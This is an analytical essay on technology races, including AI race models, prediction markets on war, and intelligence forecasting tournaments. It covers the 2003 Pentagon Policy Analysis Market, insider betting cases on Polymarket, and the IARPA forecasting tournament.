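This revises a better-known result from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which modelled teams racing to build the first true AI and concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. That paper assumed that the best-performing team always wins, which is the extreme case of the later model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, who found that telling rivals about each other's capabilities usually reduces the danger in less decisive races.

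Even in the earlier model, public knowledge of capabilities sometimes makes the race safer. For two teams with enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, its formulas give a 56% chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. With enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the figures are 33% and 42%. In both cases the risk is zero if the teams do not know even their own capability, because a team that cannot tell whether it is strong or weak has little to gain from cutting corners. In the later model, too, such ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge, but a government can hardly choose not to know what its own laboratories can do.

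Emery-Xu and colleagues match their findings to four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | South Africa's nuclear programme: little risk | ICBM race: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: little risk |

The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 showed everyone how close it and the United States were. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but it sped up and launched a satellite within four months. South Africa secretly assembled six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries can see that they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch up.

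These cases illustrate the theory but test it only weakly, because the researchers chose them to fill the four boxes and other explanations are easy to find. Countries that stay out of nuclear races also fear sanctions, and many have powerful allies to protect them. The space race killed some astronauts but did not endanger the world.

### When better information does harm

Extra effort can make more difference to who wins a race as the race goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. With so much uncertainty, extra effort gave little advantage, and American, German and Soviet scientists went on publishing important results about nuclear fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it increased spending on the project, which reached 0.4% of national income in 1944.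 The war would have encouraged secrecy and haste anyway, but the episode suggests that forecasts of technological progress can be dangerous, because a confident prediction that success is near can convince rivals that every month matters.

If the model is right, rivals should compare their capabilities early, while the outcome still depends largely on luck, and stop doing so when the race becomes close and decisive. This would be hard to carry out, because a government that published its progress for years and then stopped would reveal a good deal by stopping. Its rival might also assume the worst, as the Air Force did about Soviet missiles.

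Evidence of progress can also help a rival make progress. Soviet spies probably saved their country's bomb programme a year or two. A successful demonstration can be enough to draw in new competitors, because it proves that the technology is possible. Estimates of danger have the same problem. To convince a rival that a new pathogen could kill millions, a state may have to show how the pathogen works, which reveals part of how to make it. If the state shares only a probability, it reveals less, but the rival has less reason to believe the estimate.

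### An experiment with paired racers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online volunteers play rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

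| Units earned in a round | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback. Always choosing the unsafe option brought the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and choosing it half the time brought half that risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Both players could see their own risk, the rival's moves and the state of the race.

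The main comparison, which the researchers had registered in advance, was between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. It showed no difference, with players in both groups choosing the unsafe option about 56% of the time.

The prize helps explain why players raced as hard in the more dangerous game. In a nine-round race, two players who always played safe would tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them switched to the unsafe option just once, that player would win outright and have 110.4 units, with a 6.7% risk of losing them if the maximum risk was 60% and a 10% risk if it was 90%. On average that is worth about 103 units in the first case and 99 in the second, so the temptation to edge ahead was almost the same. But the players could have worked out that if both chose the unsafe option in every round, they would average only 27 units each at a maximum risk of 60%, and 7 at 90%.

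Players facing a maximum risk of 10% chose the unsafe option more often, 64% of the time. This comparison is weaker because the researchers added that group later and recruited it from a different mix of countries. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the group facing a maximum risk of 60% and 43% of the group facing 90%. The players' general willingness to gamble, measured separately, did not predict how they raced.

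The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the rival's previous move mattered most. Among players who had just played safe, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 90%. Another analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. It found an increase of only about a third, just short of statistical significance. Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than players reacting to each other.

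The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had played safe, those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. This difference was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern tended to reverse. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that all these findings about the race are exploratory, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

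The risk in the experiment also fell only on the player who took it. Players who stayed safe might lose the prize, but a rival's recklessness could not destroy what they had already earned, as it could with an existential risk. People might be more careful if they could ruin others as well as themselves, or less careful if their own caution no longer kept them safe. And since all the players could see how far their rivals had got, the experiment can't show whether they would have taken fewer risks if that progress had been secret.

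### When safer technology invites more racing

Research that makes a technology safer can sometimes increase the danger. Suppose a state can deploy a cautious version of a weapon, with a 2% chance of disaster, or a powerful version, with a 20% chance. Apart from the risk, the powerful version is worth 10 more to the state, which would lose 100 in a disaster. The extra risk adds an expected loss of 18, which is more than the gain of 10, so the state chooses the cautious version. If researchers then cut the powerful version's risk to 10%, the extra expected loss falls to 8, so the state switches and the chance of disaster rises from 2% to 10%. The research reduces the danger only if it brings the powerful version's risk below 2%.

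This is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks once each risk becomes smaller. The state in the example gains 2 by switching, so it has chosen well by its own standards, but a neighbouring country that gets nothing from the weapon faces five times the risk. A credible forecast that the danger is lower than people thought can have the same effect, as when the forecast of 5% ended restraint between the two states with dangerous projects.

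Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found this effect in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, using a model where states choose whether to deploy a technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. When the rivals are not using the riskiest versions, making those versions safer reduces the danger by less than expected, or even increases it.

Their model also implies that close races are not always the most dangerous. If the rivals are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly capable, it may deploy a technology it barely understands because this is its best chance of winning. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the laggard no longer has to gamble. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, it holds back until it draws level, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. Whether to keep a rival behind or help it catch up therefore depends on how desperate the rival is, which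 is at least as hard to estimate as the number of missiles it has.

Risk compensation, in which people take more risks because safety has improved, requires that they were holding back before. A reader of *notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that AI developers are giving up much for the sake of safety. If they are already going as fast as they can, safer methods just reduce the danger. This is a good objection to applying the theory to AI without checking whether developers are holding back. The effect would matter more if governments or companies began to restrain themselves, because safety research would then give them a reason to stop doing so.

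### Bargains between leader and laggard

Rivals could also agree that the laggard will give up one dangerous technology in return for the leader sharing other discoveries. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a pact in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The laggard can resume racing if the leader stops sharing, so the pact can work even when the leader could not credibly promise to pay the laggard to stay out of the race. Neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly.

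When the rewards of leading are high, the pact works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is only slightly behind presumably won't give up its good chance of winning. If it is far behind, it can't make a serious threat. The rivals therefore need at least a rough shared estimate of the gap, but each has a reason to distort it. The laggard, for example, would like to seem close enough to deserve a generous offer.

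Satellites could eventually count missile launchers, but AI is harder to measure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that tests of AI systems are imprecise and often misleading, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. AI companies' disclosures about their models may not resolve the disagreement, because a military advantage would also depend on secret systems and on how well each side used them.

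Rivals can also misjudge whether they are in the same race. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches humans across most mental tasks. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, an American crash programme could prompt China to start racing.

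## The Policy Analysis Market of 2003 and today's markets on war

The American estimates of Soviet missiles came from services that stood to gain or lose from the results. In a prediction market, people who guess wrong lose their own money, no matter who employs them. In the summer of 2003, the Pentagon was about to try such a market on events in the Middle East, but it dropped the plan within a day after two senators denounced it. Commercial exchanges have since built far larger markets on war, and some of what the senators feared has happened on them.

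### What the designers planned

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, funded the Policy Analysis Market. Prediction markets had done well at forecasting elections, film takings and printer sales, and DARPA wanted to know whether they would work on military and political questions. Net Exchange, one of the two firms that won its first grants for this work, brought in the economists Robin Hanson and David Porter of George Mason University. Hanson describes this history in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*.

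The team first hoped to forecast instability around the world, but settled for eight countries in the Middle East because the Economist Intelligence Unit charged a high price to judge afterwards how much instability there had been. For each country and each quarter, traders would forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, American military activity and American financial involvement. Other contracts would cover the American economy, world trade, American military casualties and Western casualties from terrorism. This came to about a hundred basic markets.

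Traders could also bet on combinations of events, and the designers cared most about these because they give conditional forecasts. Suppose contracts that each pay a dollar trade at these prices:

- American troops leave Saudi Arabia: 20 cents
- Unrest there rises: 18 cents
- Both happen: 6 cents

Chance of unrest if the troops leave = 6 ÷ 20 = 30%

Chance of unrest if they stay = (18 − 6) ÷ (100 − 20) = 15%

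An official could see that traders thought unrest was twice as likely after a withdrawal. As with other conditional forecasts, she would still have to ask whether the withdrawal would cause the unrest.

Eight yes-or-no events can turn out in 256 ways, which requires 255 separate prices (the last follows from the others). With so many possible bets, a buyer seldom finds anyone who wants to sell the same one. When a dozen students tried an early version for real money, they made only about a dozen trades in several days, which Hanson calls "a serious failure". The team then tested an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of any bet. Using it, six traders could set all 255 prices in five minutes, and more accurately than with the other methods the team tried.

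A market maker of this kind tends to lose money to well-informed traders, so somebody has to subsidise it. The team had $50,000 for this and therefore limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. They planned to start on 1 September 2003 with a hundred testers, who would each get $100 to trade with, and to open the market to the public in January.

### Cancelled within a day

A sample screen faintly visible in the background of the project's website listed the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, a North Korean missile attack and the overthrow of Jordan's king. On 28 July two Democratic senators showed these examples to reporters, according to the transcript *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003). Dorgan called the plan "unbelievably stupid". Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism" and said that he and Dorgan were relying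 on the website alone.

The next morning, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee told a hearing that the Pentagon had agreed to scrap the market, according to Internet News' *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme*. Hanson says nobody in Congress had first asked the team whether the accusations were true or whether it could simply drop the offending parts.

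The market was already in a weak position. It belonged to an office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral known for his part in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s. The same office ran Total Information Awareness, a project to search commercial databases on millions of Americans for signs of terrorism. The Senate had voted to end the office's funding, while the Pentagon was asking for another $8 million for research on prediction markets. Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003) noted that a few weeks later a betting site was offering odds on whether Poindexter would keep his job until the end of August.

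The designers say that the senators misdescribed the project, because it was never meant to let people bet on individual terrorist attacks. In the Nextgov article, Hanson blames the "unfortunate examples" on the website. This defence is only partly convincing, because the examples were the designers' own, and DARPA's *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003) described the research as an attempt "to predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks". In May, DARPA had explained the programme to Congress with the example of a biological attack on Israel. The senators had good reason to think that the market was about terrorism, even though most of the planned contracts were about subjects such as economic growth and troop activity.

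Hanson later rated hundreds of press articles on the market and found that the better-informed ones were more favorable to it. He had helped design the market, so he was not a neutral judge. Nobody knows whether its forecasts would have been accurate, because the Pentagon cancelled it before anyone had made a trade.

### Betting on deaths

Dorgan asked how Americans would feel if another country ran a betting site on the assassination of an American politician. The usual reply is that people already make money from forecasts of death and disaster. Life insurers do, oil traders profit when they foresee a war, and intelligence agencies pay informants for warnings. If a market on casualties helps a government prevent some of them, more people will die if it is banned.

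This seems right for contracts on casualties across a region, but it is weaker for contracts on a named person. Insurance law generally stops people from taking out a policy on a stranger's life, partly because the holder would profit from the stranger's death. The designers could easily have met this objection by dropping the assassination contract, which was only a colourful example and not needed for the forecasts they cared about.

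Dorgan's other point is harder to answer. He asked how the king of Jordan, an American ally, would feel if he learned that the Pentagon had set up a market on his overthrow. A contract on "political instability in Jordan" would be more tactful but not very different. A private exchange can offer such a contract without making the US government responsible for the insult.

Private exchanges still face the problem of bets that pay out when someone dies, though. The American exchange Kalshi offered a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office. When American and Israeli strikes killed him on 28 February 2026, Kalshi settled the contract at the last price before his death instead of paying the winners in full. It did not want anyone to profit from a killing, but many traders felt cheated.

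### Profiting from an attack

Wyden feared that terrorists would bet on attacks they were planning and use the winnings to pay for more. He gave the example of a contract that costs five cents and pays a dollar if a certain leader is assassinated. Under the designers' limits, somebody might have staked $30 on it and received $600, which is little incentive to organise an assassination. Even a plotter with dozens of false accounts would have made far less than they could by using the same knowledge to trade oil.

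He also feared that terrorists would use the market to mislead the authorities, but the same bet can't both mislead them and profit from an attack. A plotter who bets that the attack will happen makes money but pushes up the price, which warns the authorities, while betting against it hides the plan but loses money.

So the objection fails against the 2003 market, but only because the stakes were tiny. It is much stronger against a market where anonymous traders can win hundreds of thousands of dollars.

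### Manipulating the price

A government might also lose money on purpose, for example to make a rival's regime look unstable. The cost of doing so depends on the market maker. In the version that Hanson devised, known as the logarithmic market scoring rule, a trader who moves the probability from *p* to *r* receives

*b* × ln(*r* ÷ *p*) if the event happens, and

*b* × ln((1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *p*)) if it does not.

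A negative result is a loss. The sponsor chooses *b*, and on a yes-or-no question that starts at 50% the sponsor can lose at most *b* × ln 2. Splitting the $50,000 subsidy equally among a hundred separate markets would have given each $500, enough for a *b* of about 721.

Suppose the true chance of a coup is 20% and a foreign government pushes the price up to 60%. It wins about $790 if the coup happens and loses $500 if it doesn't, so it loses about $240 on average. Any government could afford that. But a trader who knows the true chance and pushes the price back down to 20% can expect to gain the same $240. The designers' main reply to this objection is therefore that manipulators pay other people to correct them. The correction happens only if somebody well informed is watching and has enough money to bet.

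Experiments have given mixed results on whether manipulators can make market prices less informative. Hanson, Porter and Ryan Oprea (2006) ran a laboratory market where each trader had a private clue to an asset's value and half of the traders earned a bonus for a higher price. Those traders bid more, but the others allowed for this when they decided which offers to accept, and prices stayed as accurate as before. Porter later worked with Cary Deck and Shengle Lin (2013) on an experiment that gave manipulators plenty of money and the sole aim of misleading observers who were making forecasts from the price. These manipulators could destroy the market's value as a source of information.

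In 2025 Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi reported a field experiment in which they made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. They could still detect the effect on prices 60 days later, although it had partly faded. Markets with more traders were harder to move, so a market on an important but obscure question, with few traders, would be among the easiest to manipulate.

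People may also be able to tamper with the evidence that decides who wins. In November 2025 somebody edited a widely used map of the war in Ukraine to show a Russian advance in the city of Myrnohrad, around the time a bet on the city's capture was due to settle. The Institute for the Study of War, the American think tank that publishes the map, said the edit was unauthorised. The designers of the 2003 market had a partial defence against this, because they would have paid professional analysts to judge the outcomes.

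### The soldier and the raid on Caracas

Prediction markets are now a large business. American exchanges listed about five new kinds of event contract a year between 2006 and 2020, but about 1,600 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). By May 2026, users of the prediction market Polymarket had bet more than $1 billion that year on military decisions and outcomes, according to CBS News's *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026). Polymarket's international platform records trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can see the bets but not the bettors' names.

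The best-documented case involves the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Prosecutors say that Gannon Van Dyke, a Special Forces master sergeant who helped plan the raid, turned $33,934 into more than $400,000 on Polymarket. That is about twelve times his stake, so the contracts must have cost roughly 8 cents per dollar of payout. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began on 7 December (Inquisitr, *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000*, 2026). His lawyers argue that the charges are novel and the trades were not a crime, while prosecutors reply that using secrets to make money on a market is ordinary insider trading (ABC News, *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal*, 2026).

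There may be many more such cases. Gillison (2026), in *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets*, reports on a study by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group. The group looked for accounts that placed at least $2,500 within an hour on outcomes with odds of 35% or less, and found 152 exceptionally successful ones that bet on military questions. These accounts made $8 million in total, and on average they won 97.2% of their bets.

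The win rate is not conclusive on its own, because the researchers picked out these accounts for having won. If 10,000 people each make five bets with a 35% chance of success, about 50 of them will win all five by luck. The traders' behaviour is stronger evidence. They typically opened an account, quickly placed a large bet on a subject where insiders might know more, and in many cases cashed out and disappeared. The group acknowledges that luck could explain some of this. Its method also misses some suspects, including Van Dyke, who built up his position too slowly to meet its criteria.

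In 2003 Wyden said anyone with inside information about an attack should call the FBI instead of buying contracts. He had terrorists in mind, but the first person to stand trial for this kind of trading is an American soldier accused of betting on an American operation.

### What regulators and legislators did

In 2010, Congress allowed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to block contracts on terrorism, assassination or war if they are against the public interest. A 2011 rule banned all contracts on these subjects from registered exchanges. But the rule did not prevent trading on American military secrets on Polymarket's international platform, which is not a registered exchange.

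By 4 December 2026 the CFTC had approved a rule that will replace the ban with a case-by-case review, starting 60 days after the rule's official publication. The CFTC expects to reject contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war "in the overwhelming majority of cases", according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). But if it issues no order by the end of a 90-day review, the exchange may keep the contract. Much will depend on how willing the CFTC is to act. As of June, its current leadership had not opened a review of any contract under the 2011 rule.

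The CFTC has accepted part of the argument for the 2003 market. In its June proposal, it counted useful information as a public benefit of prediction markets, even when nobody uses them to insure against a loss. It weighed this benefit against the danger that insiders would exploit or leak secrets. The 2003 market's designers had claimed the same benefit and had largely avoided that danger by keeping bets small.

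The authorities have also pursued individual traders. The CFTC had brought at least three cases by August, and Polymarket says it has referred dozens of accounts to the authorities. Representative Ritchie Torres responded to the Maduro bets with a bill to stop federal officials from trading on what they learn at work. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective doubts that policing traders will be enough and wants a ban on the markets where secrets are most valuable.

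### A public number that no government wrote

Two hostile governments could both look at a market price without having to accept each other's intelligence. The price is also common knowledge, and it changes within minutes of an event, whereas the climate panel takes years to update its assessments. But there seems to be no public record of officials changing a military or diplomatic decision because of a market price.

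One reason for caution is that the price comes without an explanation. A trader who knows something valuable profits by buying before anyone else finds out, so she has every reason to keep quiet until she has finished. Imagine that the price of a contract on an air strike has stood at 10 cents when an anonymous account suddenly bets $100,000 on it. If one such bet in four comes from an insider who knows that the strike will happen, and the rest come from people who know nothing special, the chance of a strike is now about a third:

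0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 10% = 32.5%

If nine in ten come from insiders, it is 91%. The government that expects to be bombed cannot tell which of these figures is closer to the truth.

Imitators make the price harder to interpret. Hours before the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, one of the suspicious accounts bet that they would happen. An automated trader then copied the bet with $200,000, and a wealthy trader copied it with $100,000. An observer might have mistaken the three bets for independent opinions.

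If the signal is genuine, it may be worse. David Szakonyi, a co-founder of the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, thinks it "would be naive" to think that foreign intelligence agencies do not watch these markets. A government that learns from a price that an attack is coming can move its leaders and warn its air defences, or strike first. More trading by insiders makes prices more accurate but also reveals more secrets. Keeping every insider out would protect those secrets, but prices would then reflect little more than what newspapers already report.

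Markets on slow-moving dangers would leak much less secret information, because few people hold a secret that settles whether a region will become unstable or whether a treaty would prevent a war. These are the questions governments most need to share, but they attract few traders. Sport reportedly makes up more than 85% of trading on Kalshi. Long-term contracts also tie up money. If savers can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a contract certain to pay a dollar in 14 years is worth only about 50 cents today, so its price would suggest a probability of about 50% unless the exchange paid interest. As Bostrom pointed out, a market on human extinction could not work at all.

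A sponsor could subsidize the neglected questions to attract traders, as DARPA intended to do. But if one government pays, its rivals may suspect it of steering the market, and its own legislators may ask why public money is going to gamblers. Several governments could share the cost, which would be trivial at the scale of the 2003 plan. Each would still need to be ready to defend the market when critics publicize its most distasteful contract.

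## Forecasting tournaments and markets inside intelligence agencies

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that produced the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65%. This surprised the planning head, because his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

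Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what probability they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that this shook him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department, because the board members had worked over the text together and still failed to understand one another. The attack never came, but that does not show whose figure was best, since an estimate of 65% leaves about a one-in-three chance of no attack.

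Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that gave each phrase a range of probabilities. Some officials pinned it to their walls, others laughed at it, and Kent gave up hope of an official vocabulary. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a CIA survey that found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other expressions. American agencies adopted official ranges only in 2015. British agencies use a similar scale.

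| Term | Kent's chart | American scale | British scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 95–100% |
| Very likely | | 80–95% | 80–90% |
| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 40–50% (called a "realistic possibility") |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 25–35% |
| Very unlikely | | 5–20% | 10–20% |
| Almost no chance | 2–12% | 1–5% | 0–5% |

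*A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) says the American ranges are too wide. The example of two states with dangerous projects supports this view. Those states could agree on restraint when a credible forecast put the risk at 12% but gave it up when the forecast was 5%, yet an American analyst could call both risks "very unlikely".

### The IARPA tournament

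From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament among five teams from universities and industry. The teams recruited their own forecasters and answered about 500 questions, such as whether the euro would fall below $1.20 within a year or whether Tunisia's president would flee within six months. They sent in updated probabilities every day. IARPA calculated a Brier score for each day and averaged the results, so teams scored better if they reached the right answer early.

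The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won easily. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* repeats the project's own claim that its best forecasts were 35–72% more accurate than those of the other four teams. IARPA dropped the other teams after two years.

The project differed from others in its training, teamwork, selection of good forecasters and way of combining their answers. It randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams, so the effects of training and teamwork are fairly clear.

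The training took less than an hour. It taught people to spot common biases and to start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened. Over the four years, it improved Brier scores by roughly 6–11%. In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that in the first year, teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone.

Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* reports that the researchers had not set out to find superforecasters. After the first year, they put the top 2% of forecasters in teams together. These forecasters' scores then improved by about half, and in a typical year about 70% of superforecasters kept their place in the top group. If they had only been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average. Selection therefore seems to have contributed more than training or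 ordinary teamwork. But the elite teams also gave their members better teammates and more encouragement, and the project could not separate these benefits from talent.

The last step was to combine the forecasts. The project gave more weight to people with good records, then often pushed the result away from 50%. Suppose several forecasters each say 70%, and each has seen different evidence. Their average is 70%, but somebody who had seen all the evidence would probably be more confident. One way to allow for this is to square the odds:

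70% is odds of 7 to 3

7² to 3² is 49 to 9, or about 84%

The adjustment would be a mistake if the forecasters all had the same information. It therefore helped less with superforecaster teams, whose members had already shared what they knew.

### The claim that amateurs beat the spies

In November 2013, Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the project's superforecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret material. In other versions of the claim, the margin is 25–30% or about 34%. The claim has become the tournament's best-known result, but the evidence for it is thin.

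The project competed against a prediction market on the agencies' classified network. Analysts and contractors traded there voluntarily, for points, often on questions outside their own subjects. Nobody compared the superforecasters with the government's leading specialists on a question's subject, such as North Korea. One official told Ciocca and colleagues that there was also "a fair amount of gaming" on the market, where traders could earn points through clever timing without forecasting better.

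The comparison also didn't separate the effect of who was forecasting from the effect of how their forecasts were combined. The project weighted and adjusted the forecasts of thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, while the agencies' analysts were represented by a market price. If the agencies had collected their analysts' individual probabilities and combined them the way the project did, the gap might have been smaller.

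The published comparison that people usually cite covers August 2013 to May 2014, so it was unfinished when Ignatius wrote his column. Most of the figures come from people connected with the project. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote two of the main reports on forecasting in American intelligence, has disclosed that he was an investigator on the project.

A 34% lower Brier score is also a smaller difference than it may sound. A forecaster who always gives 70% to the outcome that occurs scores 0.09, and one who always gives it about 76% scores 34% lower. Six percentage points can be worth a lot to a trader who makes hundreds of bets, but they would change a government's decision only if they moved the estimate past a threshold.

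We can still safely conclude that well-organised outsiders can at least compete with a prediction market of analysts with security clearances on questions that newspapers cover. This is surprising, and useful for anyone who wants several governments to trust the same forecast, because outsiders can publish their evidence.

A second claim, made by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner in 2018, is that the analysts' market was more accurate than the agencies' ordinary reports. The reports rarely gave numbers, so Stastny and Lehner asked five analysts who had not worked on them to make their own forecasts, then read each report and state the probability it implied. Mandel's reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (2019), found that the five analysts' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market. These forecasts also closely resembled the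 probabilities the five had supposedly found in the reports, so the 2018 study may have measured the readers' opinions as much as the reports' accuracy.

Analysts who give numerical probabilities can forecast well. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit that required such numbers. The analysts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and their main fault was too little confidence.

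### Three platforms that closed

Agencies and their partners tried three times to turn this research into a regular service.

| Platform | Dates | Scale | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Community Prediction Market (US) | 2010–2020 | About 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people | 10–20 finished intelligence reports cited it |
| Cosmic Bazaar (UK) | Launched April 2020 | 19,000 forecasts by November 2021 | No decision on the public record |
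| INFER, later the RAND Forecasting Initiative (US) | 2022 to 2026 | 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people | Research by RAND, some of it for the government |

*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) is the source of the figures for the American market. The estimate that 10–20 reports used the market is one official's recollection. Even if there were 20, the market collected 9,500 forecasts for each report that used it.

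The market seems to have closed because no other agency would keep running it, not because of its accuracy. IARPA develops new methods but does not run permanent services, so it needed another agency to take over. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, did so for a while and then handed the market back. IARPA decided that running it was not its job, and the funding expired in 2020. The tournament's methods had even less effect. Agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training course, but none of the 25 people whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put forecasts from its polls into a finished report.

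Forecasters on Cosmic Bazaar entered probabilities directly instead of trading in a market. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies forecast questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date. About 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries took part in the site's first year. According to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, they forecast anonymously and could debate the questions. The site ranked them by accuracy.

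A former Treasury official who now trains British departments in forecasting says that both governments have closed their internal platforms. Samotin and colleagues confirm that the American market closed. The official's statement seems to be the only public evidence that Cosmic Bazaar has closed, and the official gives no date or reason.

INFER grew out of a forecasting site at Georgetown University. The University of Maryland launched it to the public in February 2022, with plans for two more sites restricted to government staff. Its first questions were about artificial intelligence, quantum computing, biotechnology and climate change. RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, took over the platform in 2024.

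RAND (2024) described several uses of forecasts in research and analysis. Forecasts about Russian propaganda before Germany's 2025 election went to a team studying information warfare. Others helped researchers judge whether China could build its own advanced chipmaking machines, and an unnamed government client received forecasts about security crises around the world. RAND did not describe any decision that changed as a result.

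In May 2025, RAND still hoped to become the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). By August 2026 it had closed its forecasting platform, leaving only an archive. RAND gives no reason for the closure, but a lack of money may have contributed. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* reports that Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, made a two-year gift of $3.4 million in August 2024, which RAND's president, Jason Matheny, put towards the platform. The platform closed even though Matheny believed in forecasting and had set up the original tournament at IARPA.

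### Why officials did not use the forecasts

Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how new forecasting programmes could survive beyond the research stage. From the answers, they counted how many pointed to each of five obstacles:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Ignorance or doubt about the forecasts' accuracy | 48% |
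| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

Most of the interviewees already had some connection with forecasting, and nobody has tested their opinions about the causes. But if they are right, a better website or a clearer explanation of the method would have made little difference.

Vague language protects both writers and readers from blame. Kent complained about colleagues he called "poets", who liked using phrases such as "distinctly possible" to hint at odds without committing to them. In 1961 the American military chiefs told President Kennedy that a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The officer responsible for the phrase meant about 30%. Kennedy approved the landing, which failed within days. The chiefs could point to the doubts they had expressed, and Kennedy could reply that they had not opposed the plan. Both positions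 would have been harder to defend if the chiefs had written "30%".

Numerical forecasts can also expose analysts to unfair blame. If an analyst gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, many people will say she was wrong, although such events should fail to happen three times in ten. One interviewee thought middle managers would fear a system that "would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Fear of blame would fit the Canadian forecasts, in which analysts were most underconfident about the subjects that mattered most to policymakers.

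Missing a disaster and raising a false alarm rarely bring equal blame. Suppose an analyst expects ten times as much blame for missing an attack as for predicting one that never comes. To minimize her expected blame, she should raise the alarm whenever the probability is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If false alarms bring ten times as much blame, she should keep quiet until the probability reaches about 91%. Two honest analysts with the same evidence could therefore differ on whether to raise the alarm because they face different blame for being wrong.

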